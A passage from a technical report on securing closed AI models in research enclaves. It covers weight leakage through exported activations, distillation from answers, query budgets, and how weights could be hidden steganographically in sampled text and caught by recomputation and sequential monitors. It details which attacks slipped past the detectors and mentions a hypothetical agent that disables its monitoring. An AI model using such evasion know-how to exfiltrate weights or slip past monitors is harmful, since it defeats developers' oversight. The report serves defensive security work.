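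An honest researcher could accidentally export both the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix. McDougall and colleagues record activations at three places in each layer: just before the last matrix of the attention block, at the output of the feed-forward block, and in the residual stream after both. In many models, the residual stream after a layer is the sum of the stream before it, the attention output and the feed-forward output. Anyone with these recordings from two neighbouring layers could find the attention output by subtraction, and would then have both the inputs and outputs of the last attention matrix.

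Combining activations with logits causes a similar problem at the model's last layer. An outsider who had both could solve for the output matrix exactly, because the last layer's activations are the hidden vectors that Carlini and colleagues could not recover. Even if the enclave released logits for only four tokens, the outsider could find those tokens' rows of the matrix.

The simplest safeguard is to release activations from only one place in the model and to check each new request against everything already exported. Tlaie and Farrell list sparse autoencoders and steering vectors among the methods that need information from only one layer at a time, so this rule would still allow a good deal of research.

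The enclave could also multiply all the activations from one place in the model by a secret rotation before releasing them. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so a linear probe trained on the rotated activations would work just as well. If each place had a different rotation, a thief who collected activations from both sides of *W* would find only a rotated version of it. However, colleagues could no longer compare the activations with the model's output matrix, and the method needs testing against attackers who combine many layers.

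### Activations as training data for a copy

An outsider could also use activations to train a copy without recovering any weights. In this kind of distillation, the copy, or student, learns to match the original's internal states as well as its outputs. Several experiments have measured how much the internal states add:

| Experiment | Outputs only | Outputs and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects in a story, 3-billion-weight student | 78% | 82% |
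| MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 65.9% | 67.5% |

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained a student model to match only the attention heads that earlier research had linked to a task on which the original model scored 85 per cent. Matching heads at random cut the student's score to 63 per cent, so the method depended on knowing which parts of the model matter. An interpretability report that identified those parts could therefore help someone copy the model if they also had the activations from those parts.

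*Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) found that training on activations alone produced a student model that scored only about 28 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, and 4 per cent on GSM8K.

Larger experiments also found modest benefits. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) trained student models of up to 735 million weights on as many as 168 billion tokens. Adding the teacher's activations to the training consistently helped the students predict text but did not consistently improve their scores on other tasks. One layer's activations from the example model for 168 billion tokens would total 2.8 million GB, which would take about 7,500 years to export at 1 GB a day.

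*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) found a gain of 2 to 3 per cent on a test of common sense. But its student models started with layers copied from the original model, and a thief without the weights could not copy those layers.

Interpretability tools can make the matching more effective. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the logit lens, which turns intermediate activations into predictions of the next token, and trains the student to match those predictions. Matching five intermediate layers worked best.

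These results suggest that activations can supplement a model's outputs but are a poor replacement for them. However, most of the experiments compared activations with full logits. Activations might add more for a copier who otherwise had only text, like most customers of closed models.

Rotating the activations would not prevent their use for distillation. Wadhwa and colleagues compare the two models by measuring which inputs each one treats as similar, and rotations leave those similarities unchanged. A table of similarities between inputs would be enough for their method, even without the raw activations. A developer worried about distillation should therefore count similarity tables and scores for individual examples as training data.

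### What developers have published

Anthropic has generally published findings about its closed models and released the tools for open ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues published attribution graphs and examples of features, but not the transcoder. They shared more about the 18-layer research model, including an interactive view of the connections among 2,931 features involved in addition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published case studies of Claude Opus 4.6 and released their code, along with trained tools for open models.

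Anthropic did the same with the Jacobian lens, describing what it found in Claude, releasing the code and offering a demonstration on open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring interpretability tools, now provides ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama with 70 billion weights.

Developers of open models can release complete dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes dictionaries with about a million features for some layers. According to Google DeepMind, producing it involved storing about 110 million GB of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters, over 20 times as many as in the five models combined. Neuronpedia also lists a collection from Alibaba for its Qwen models and dictionaries by independent researchers for other open models. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues released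 a sparse autoencoder for a model as large as the example (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, 2025).

These releases are weak evidence that a closed model's dictionaries would be safe to publish, because anyone can already download the weights of the models they describe. But a team could use them to run the missing experiment, by training new attention layers around the published Gemma 3 transcoders and comparing the result with a model of the same size trained from scratch for as long. If the transcoders saved much of the training, developers would have good reason to keep complete sets inside the enclave, even when they fit within a project's export budget.

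## How many answers it takes to copy a model's abilities

A rival can copy much of what a model does by training another model, the student, on answers from the original, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it requires no transcoders or other record of the original's internals. A limit on exported bytes does little to prevent it, so an enclave also needs a query budget. To set one, the developer has to know how many answers it takes to train a useful copy and how many an honest evaluation needs.

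### What the student learns from

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, distillation traditionally meant training a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible output. The term now also covers training on the teacher's written answers or its reasoning, and using the teacher to judge the student's attempts.

With written answers, training raises the probability *q* that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, by minimising −log *q*(*t*) for each token *t*. With probabilities, it minimises

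−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and gives "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 8 per cent. A single written answer shows the student only one of these. The rival would need about 740 repeated answers to estimate the 8 per cent figure with a typical error of one percentage point.

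Exporting all the example model's logits for that token takes 256 KB, but the three most likely tokens and their probabilities take about 12 bytes. A byte limit therefore restricts complete lists far more than short ones. Fang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* that existing defences concentrate on text and leave distillation from logits largely unexplored.

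Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are larger than final answers but teach a student model more. The answer to a competition maths problem may be a three-digit number, which doesn't show how to solve the problem. A trace of 5,000 tokens takes up about 11 KB and gives the student a worked solution to imitate.

A judge outputs very little data. A mark out of ten carries less than 4 bits, so a million marks would fit into about 0.4 MB. But feedback on a student model's own attempts can teach it a great deal. In the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a student that only copied a teacher's outputs scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while one that also had the teacher assess its attempts scored 74.4 per cent. The teacher assessed every token, so the feedback was much richer than a single mark.

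### Why a small set can be enough

The student usually starts out as a capable model, and the copier can improve it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. A student that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries has a 0.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If imitating the teacher raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance becomes 57 per cent. The copier can then continue with reinforcement learning on its own computers, without any more of the teacher's answers.

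Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in small open models trained on mathematics. Imitation let a student model solve a wider range of problems when it had many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

The best-known small training set is s1, which Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuned model outperformed o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics. Assuming 5,000 tokens per trace, the set would take up about 11 MB, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the example model. But the open model was already strong and the gains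 were in a narrow area, so s1 is better evidence that a few examples can bring out a skill than that they can copy a whole model.

Copying a wider range of abilities probably takes more answers. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 counted a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker collected roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the student model improved on tests of agents in high-risk areas such as coding, hacking and biology. Agent transcripts can be long, but even at an assumed 20,000 tokens each, 10,000 of them would total 425 MB, or 0.3 per cent of the size of the example model.

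### The campaigns against commercial models

Companies accused of distillation have collected far more than this. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An exchange is one request and the model's response. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported larger figures. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 tokens per response.

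| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure | Size of the September responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 321 GB |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 49 GB |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 26 GB |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 7 GB |
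| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 0.9 GB |

On the same assumption, February's 16 million exchanges would total about 34 GB, a quarter the size of the example model. Alibaba's exchanges would total more than twice the example model's size, although the weights of the models Alibaba targeted may take up several terabytes. Distillation can require far fewer bytes than stealing the weights, but these companies did not try to use as few as possible.

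The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the student model gained. Anthropic attributes most of Zhipu's exchanges to cleaning up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, many of which may have been of little use for training. Anthropic also writes that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested, but it doesn't say how many. Measuring the benefit properly would require training the same student model with and without Claude's answers.

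The joint warning mentioned earlier is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies say distillation greatly shortens development and cuts costs, but they don't estimate either saving.

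The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. The original R1 therefore could not have learned from them, though later versions of DeepSeek's models could have.

DeepSeek denied similar allegations in 2025, as Javaheri and colleagues note. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model might have included text written by other companies' models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that the Chinese government responded to the 2026 accusations by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

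### Hiding the reasoning

Developers have responded mainly by hiding reasoning traces. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, suggests that fear of distillation was probably why Google quickly stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning. Most closed models now return a summary of their reasoning instead.

The value of this protection depends on how much worse a student does with summaries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the defences Anthropic announced in October, describes one comparison. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing 500 real software bugs, and a student trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The difference of 43 problems is unlikely to be due to which problems the test contains.

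These two scores don't show how much either student learned, because that also depends on their scores before training. If both started at 70 per cent, training on the summaries added almost nothing. If both started at 40 per cent, it produced about four-fifths of the gain from training on the full reasoning.

OpenAI also found, in tests on coding and defensive security, that students trained on exact reasoning traces beat those trained on summaries, even after light reinforcement learning (summarised in O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Javaheri and colleagues, however, found that after reinforcement learning, small students trained on mathematics did about as well with summaries as with full reasoning. The kind of task, the size of the student or the amount of reinforcement learning could explain the disagreement. Summaries at least make a copier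 do more work, but removing still more information would also hurt honest users, since a mathematician needs the steps of a proof as much as a copier does.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new safeguards cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring this by the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. Such a cut may not reduce the quality of the copies as much. If all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had yielded reasoning, a 99 per cent cut would still leave 1.5 million traces, 1,500 times as many as in s1.

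OpenAI counts successful attacks instead. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes one campaign to extract protected reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published two months later, sets out the company's wider defences. According to O’Shei, attempts to extract reasoning in an internal test succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a million attempts would still yield 2,000 traces, but OpenAI would also have 998,000 failed attempts to notice.

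### What the restrictions cost honest users

许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. At that rate, an evaluator who sent 10,000 requests would have fewer than ten wrongly flagged on average. An evaluator studying how a model reasons could have more, because her requests may resemble attempts to extract its reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that a customer may have to pay for a legitimate request that the system blocks. 许 also reports that Anthropic has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic.

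Another measure restricts how software can edit a conversation. Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the earlier messages at each turn. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the service now returns an error if the messages, tools or instructions before the reasoning have changed. Developers whose programs shorten old messages to save space may have to rewrite those programs. They can instead have the service drop the affected reasoning, but the model may then use many more tokens. The rule covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but on several slightly older models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

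The rule also prevents a useful experiment: changing an early message, keeping the model's later reasoning, and checking whether the model acts differently. An enclave could still allow this experiment. As public services hide more reasoning, researchers will need enclaves more, and any reasoning they export will be more useful to anyone trying to copy the model.

O'Shei opposes hiding a model's reasoning even from ordinary customers, who pay for it and may need it to notice that an agent has gone wrong. An evaluator who finds such a case can't convince critics with a summary, because they could reasonably ask whether it left something out. The evaluator could export a few complete reasoning traces without giving someone trying to copy the model much to train on.

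Developers could also release reasoning in a less useful form. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to rewrite reasoning traces so that they teach a student model less, or so that a student trained on them carries a detectable mark. NSA, CISA and FBI similarly advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. If a company mistook an evaluator for a distiller, this would ruin the evaluation, because the evaluator would unknowingly be measuring altered responses.

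An older method, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's choice of words to make its answers less useful for training a student model. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, even the mildest setting reduced the teacher's performance by 10 per cent, and after reinforcement learning the student did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. An enclave should keep such changes out of its evaluations. If the developer wants to mark exported traces, it should mark only the copies that leave and keep the originals inside for anyone checking the result.

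### How many answers an evaluation needs

The precision of a measured failure rate depends on the number of answers. If a model fails with probability *p* and the evaluator collects *n* independent answers, the standard error, or typical error of her estimate, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a 5 per cent failure rate and 1,000 answers, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Researchers usually report a range of about two standard errors on either side, here 3.6 to 6.4 per cent. The table compares different numbers of answers with the evidence on distillation.

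| Answers | Range around a 5% failure rate | Distillation evidence at this scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% to 9.3% | – |
| 1,000 | 3.6% to 6.4% | The s1 training set |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | Anthropic's rough minimum for a successful attack |
| 150,000 | 4.9% to 5.1% | DeepSeek's exchanges, as reported in February |
| 16 million | 4.99% to 5.01% | All the exchanges reported in February |

A set of about 1,000 to 10,000 answers could serve either an ordinary evaluation or useful distillation, and testing for rare behaviour extends this overlap to larger sets. If an agent disables its monitoring in one run out of 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Comparing ten versions of a model may take ten times as many answers as testing one.

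Few evaluators need 150,000 answers to measure a single failure rate, because the extra precision would seldom change a decision. But a limit just below that number would be far too high to prevent distillation, and lowering it below 1,000 would ruin many evaluations.

The content of the answers matters as well as their number. The s1 set consists of worked solutions to hard problems. A test of safeguards might instead produce a thousand short refusals, which would mainly teach a student model to refuse. An evaluation of coding agents is harder to distinguish from distillation, because long, successful transcripts of software work are what the accused companies were trying to collect.

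### Setting a query budget for an enclave

An evaluator needs to export only some of the answers the enclave generates for her, so the developer can allow many runs but far fewer exported answers. Suppose she runs 10,000 prompts and 500 responses fail. She could export the failure rate, all 500 failures and a random 200 of the successes, so that others can check her grading. At 500 tokens each, these 700 answers total about 0.7 MB. If a failure means that the model gave dangerous instructions, she should leave those answers inside and export descriptions of them.

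Scoring inside the enclave is particularly useful for coding. The enclave can run the model's code against each problem's tests and export one bit for whether it passed, which comes to 500 bits for SWE-bench Verified. A copier would learn which problems the model solved but not how.

This protection fails if the enclave's model does the scoring and the researcher supplies the answers. She could upload her own model's answers, export the scores and use them to train it by reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for this purpose. Scores that the enclave's model gives to outside text should therefore count against the query budget, and the researcher should be able to export only their average unless she has a good reason to need individual scores.

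Reasoning traces need a separate limit. The 100 MB project budget worked out earlier to protect the weights would hold about 9,400 traces of 5,000 tokens, enough for nine sets the size of s1. Even the 9 MB budget would hold about 850. For an unreleased model, a cautious developer might start by limiting each project to 1,000 exported answers and 50 complete traces, and all projects together to fewer than 1,000 traces. These numbers are a matter of judgement, and researchers studying reasoning could make a case for more. For a model already on sale, the limit on final answers could be much looser, but the limit on hidden reasoning should stay.

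Limits on each account do little to stop a copier who has many accounts. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign, at its peak, made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 900 a day, which might pass for a busy developer's use. Javaheri and colleagues therefore favour defences that examine related requests together, but these are hard to build for a public service when attackers hide the links between their accounts.

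An enclave has a much easier task because it has few users and knows who they are. It can add up exports by project, model, employer and funder. It should count identical answers only once, since ten teams that export the same answers to the same benchmark give a copier no more than one team would. A group with projects at five developers could still collect five export allowances, one from each. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies compare activity across providers to find distributed campaigns, and enclaves could do the same with their export records.

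A rate limit is useful mainly for giving reviewers time. The enclave could release the first 100 answers, let a reviewer compare them with the approved plan, and then release the rest. If the total is only 1,000 answers, a strict daily limit adds little security and makes mistakes slower to correct.

Limiting the topics of exported answers works best when the developer fears losing particular knowledge. The developer can approve the questions before the run and refuse to export solutions to problems the evaluation doesn't require. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable after safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. But Anthropic also found that a student model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contain little about either, because general reasoning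 carries over to other subjects. Even ten thousand solutions to harmless mathematics problems may therefore need protection.

A developer that doubts whether an export is safe can test it by training an open student model on the proposed files. For comparison, it would train the same student on the same number of answers from a public model. The test should include reinforcement learning, since Javaheri and colleagues showed that a defence can look effective before that stage and fail after it. The test would be fairly cheap for a thousand answers. Publishing the results would give other enclaves a measure of how much ability a given number of answers can transfer, which the reports on Chinese companies lack.

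## Whether hidden data can pass within permitted outputs

A limit on the number of exported answers doesn't control what each answer contains. Someone who controls the software that produces an answer could hide other data, such as part of the weights, in ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography. This could be an intruder who has taken over the server or a researcher whose own code runs in the enclave.

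A reviewer who finds nothing strange in the text has little evidence that it contains no hidden data. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that, if ordinary cryptography is secure, a sender can hide data so well that no practical test of the text alone will flag it noticeably more often than it flags honest text. The counting rule still limits how much data can be hidden, but a thousand answers of 500 tokens each could carry up to 1 MB. To get a lower limit, the enclave has to check how the text was produced, which it can do by computing the text again.

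### Recomputing an answer

A computer can repeat a language model's seemingly random choice of words. The model gives every token a probability, and the program picks a token using a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. So a given model, prompt and seed should produce only one possible answer.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a way to check a server that an attacker may control. A secure log records every prompt, answer and seed. A trusted second machine picks logged answers at random, recomputes the model's probabilities and compares each token with the one the seed should have produced. The second machine can process a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware more efficiently than generating the answer token by token.

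The two machines produce the same token more than 98 per cent of the time. The other tokens differ mainly because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) as 1.01. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling at once.

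These tiny differences matter only when the choice between two tokens is close. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 62 per cent and "no" 38 per cent, and the program picks "yes" if the pseudorandom number is below 0.62. If the number is 0.30, an honest server will return "yes" on any hardware, so a "no" would be very suspicious. If it is 0.6199, an honest server might return either. The second machine therefore scores each token by how likely it is that rounding noise on an honest server would produce it.

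### How much room the noise leaves

An attacker can safely send any token that the check would accept. If the check would accept *aₜ* different tokens at position *t*, the hidden information in the whole answer is at most

Σ log₂ *aₜ* bits.

A position with only one acceptable token can carry no hidden data, and a position with two can carry at most one bit. If 2 per cent of positions had two acceptable tokens and the rest had one, the output could carry an average of up to 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 for unchecked text.

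The actual detector is more tolerant than this. It labels a token safe if honest noise could plausibly have produced it. It labels any other token suspicious if the token is among the model's top few choices, and dangerous if not. With a cut-off at the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested the detector on four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the possible hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of what unchecked text could carry. That slows a theft more than 200-fold, so a two-day theft would take over a year. The researchers report in the abstract that the detector labels less than 0.01 per cent of honest tokens dangerous, but they describe this false-positive rate only as "minimal" when discussing the results. In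 the main results, the detector was also allowed to label up to 0.5 per cent of tokens suspicious.

Reducing an enclave's hidden capacity from 17 bits per token to 0.5 per cent of that would leave about 0.085 bits per token. A thousand answers of 500 tokens could then hide about 5 KB instead of 1 MB. That 5 KB would hold fewer than 2,700 of the example model's 70 billion weights. Larger systems could still leak far more. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that about 0.1 bits per token remain after this kind of check. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors could still leak 1 TB in under three days. Because the leak grows with the volume of output, recomputation works best alongside a cap on that volume.

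Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe their figures as upper bounds, because they assume that the attacker's accomplice knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. But they don't know how many close choices an attacker could create by picking unusual prompts. The bound also weakened slightly for prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. The method depends on complete logs, an uncompromised second machine and seeds that the attacker cannot choose. It does not stop data from leaving by other means, such as the timing of responses.

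The attacker must also be unable to predict which answers the second machine will check. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, checking 460 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. An enclave that exports only a thousand answers can check them all.

### Monitoring without a fixed end

At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent of tokens, about one in twenty honest 500-token answers would set off an alarm. A security team therefore has to combine evidence from many answers before accusing anyone. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If the team ran 250 separate tests on honest answers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one.

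Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, avoid this with an e-process, a running score that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a kind that noise rarely causes, and 0 otherwise. The value *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before seeing the answer.

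Suppose *q* is 0.2 and *λ* is 2. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.6, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.6. On an honest server the average factor is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If an attacker causes mismatches in half the answers, a typical pair of answers multiplies the score by 1.56, and it passes 200 after about 24 answers.

Ville's inequality implies that an honest server's score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating *q* brings the total risk to 1 per cent. The team can check the score after every answer and stop or continue as it likes without raising that risk.

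Between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained a mismatch, depending on the model, so the monitor can't just count such answers. It also accounts for how close each choice was. Honest servers mismatched on roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the closest choices but on fewer than 0.1 per cent of the clearest ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues average seven scores, each with a different threshold for closeness.

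The tests included attackers with and without the seed. Those who had it could imitate honest noise. The last column covers the highest rate of hidden data tested for attackers with the seed, between 0.03 and 0.05 bits per token.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Median answers before alarm, seed unknown | Attacks caught within 250 answers, seed known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 100% |
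| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% |

The monitor caught every attack without the seed and raised no false alarms. A comparison alarm that went off at the first token in Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues' dangerous class flagged at least 98 per cent of honest sequences and missed every attack without the seed. However, all the honest sequences for a model came from reshuffling the same 250 answers, so the theorem is stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the experiment.

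The two models on which attacks were hardest to detect are both mixture-of-experts models, where small rounding differences may change which experts handle a token. Four models are too few to establish that this is the reason. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attack that escaped detection carried 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief would need more than 5 billion answers of 500 tokens to remove even a 10 GB compressed copy of the example model, but a single answer could carry the model's width, which takes 14 bits.

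An enclave can make detection much easier by keeping the seed in a separate component that neither the researcher's code nor the model server can read. Calibration is harder because the 1 per cent guarantee holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as when the team measured honest behaviour. A chatbot's traffic may be fairly stable, but a researcher changes her prompts in response to what she finds. Without a new calibration for each major change, the monitor could flag a new experiment as an attack.

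### Removing the noise

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the operator keeps better records. To reproduce an output, the second machine needs to know the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work and how many requests they processed together at each step. With these fixed, repeated runs of almost every model tested gave results identical down to the last bit. The exceptions used software for compressed weights that added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

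The second machine doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia processors. In a test on one attention block of a small Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. A check can then require an exact match, with no allowance for noise in which someone could hide data.

In *LLM-42* (2026), the server replays recent tokens in a fixed order and releases them only if they match. This makes answers reproducible, but a compromised server could skip the replay, so an enclave would still need a trusted second machine.

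### Which research exports the enclave can recompute

Research exports include numbers and files as well as text, and some are much easier to recompute than others.

| Export | What the second machine does | Expected match |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Grades the logged answers again | Exact, if a fixed program does the grading |
| Text | Processes it in one pass with the seed | Exact with full records, otherwise over 98% of tokens |
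| Logits or activations | Runs the same text through the model | Exact with full records, otherwise many tiny differences |
| Probe | Trains it again on the same activations | Exact or very close |
| Sparse autoencoder | Repeats a long training run | Often only approximate |
| Researcher's notes | Has nothing to run | None |

Noise leaves more room for hidden data in files of numbers than in text. If noise affected the last 2 of the 16 bits in each activation, the check would have to accept any value for those bits. The 164 MB file of activations from 10,000 tokens could then hide about 20 MB. Rounding off the unreliable bits before export would remove most of that room, and few analyses would need those bits.

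Long training runs are the hardest to check. A tiny difference in an early step affects every later one, and repeating the run doubles the computation. Cankaya tested only inference, not training, and notes that some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers of the largest models already prefer versions that don't. Retraining a small adapter to check its origin is feasible, but retraining a sparse autoencoder on a billion tokens would be much harder. The enclave could instead save the autoencoder at intervals and rerun a few stretches chosen at random. If someone had tampered with one stretch out of 100, rerunning ten would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The last stretch would always need checking, since it produces the file that leaves the enclave.

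Recomputation can confirm that the approved code ran on the approved data, but not that the approval was justified. If the code copies a column of a weight matrix into a file labelled as a probe, a second machine that reruns it will produce an identical file and the check will pass. The check also misses selective reporting. A researcher who could run a prompt with 1,000 different seeds and choose which answer to export could convey up to 10 bits through that choice, even though every answer was genuine. The enclave should therefore fix the seeds in advance and log every retry.

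Researchers can usually wait for their results, so the enclave could recompute them on a trusted machine and export only that copy. Anything a compromised server had hidden in the original would then stay inside. This would work for scores, text and activations, but the exported results would have to be computed twice.

### Compressing what may leave

Recomputation limits how much data can be hidden in each answer. Compression can make legitimate text take up less space, so the developer can lower the cap on total output without blocking any of that text, which leaves a thief less room to smuggle data out. The 2024 proposal from Redwood Research already combined compressing a model's answers with restricting uploads.

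Language models are good at compressing text because they are good at predicting it. Arithmetic coding encodes a token to which the model gave probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a 50 per cent chance takes 1 bit and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance takes about 10. The recipient recovers the exact text by running the same public model.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) halved the compressed size of text by adding adapters trained on particular subjects. They also tried methods that don't preserve the original wording. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* applies each method to its example of a 1 TB model and 1 TB of outgoing text a day.

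| Method | Time to steal the model | Original wording kept? |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 day | Yes |
| Ordinary language model | 5 days | Yes |
| Language model with subject adapters | 10 days | Yes |
| Shorter rewriting, then compression | 20 days | No |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 250 days, if it worked reliably | No |

In the last method, a small model outside the enclave drafts an answer, asks a larger model ten yes-or-no questions, and uses the replies to revise the draft. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 19 per cent of its mistakes when it answered its own questions and 23 per cent when the larger model answered them.

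An evaluator needs the model's exact words as evidence, so neither of the last two methods suits her, but lossless compression does. With it, an enclave that exported only text could lower a cap of 27 MB a day to about 3 MB without delaying any answers, and a theft that would have taken a year at 14-fold compression would take about ten years. Activations and adapters would need a separate allowance.

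## Whether reviewers can catch a harmful export

Recomputing a file confirms where it came from, but not whether it should leave the enclave. In an airlock, a reviewer decides that for each export. Enclaves for secret AI models are too new to have a record of how well this works. The closest record comes from trusted research environments, the secure systems in which researchers analyse confidential health records and other personal data. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 operators of such environments about their checks.

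### From request to decision

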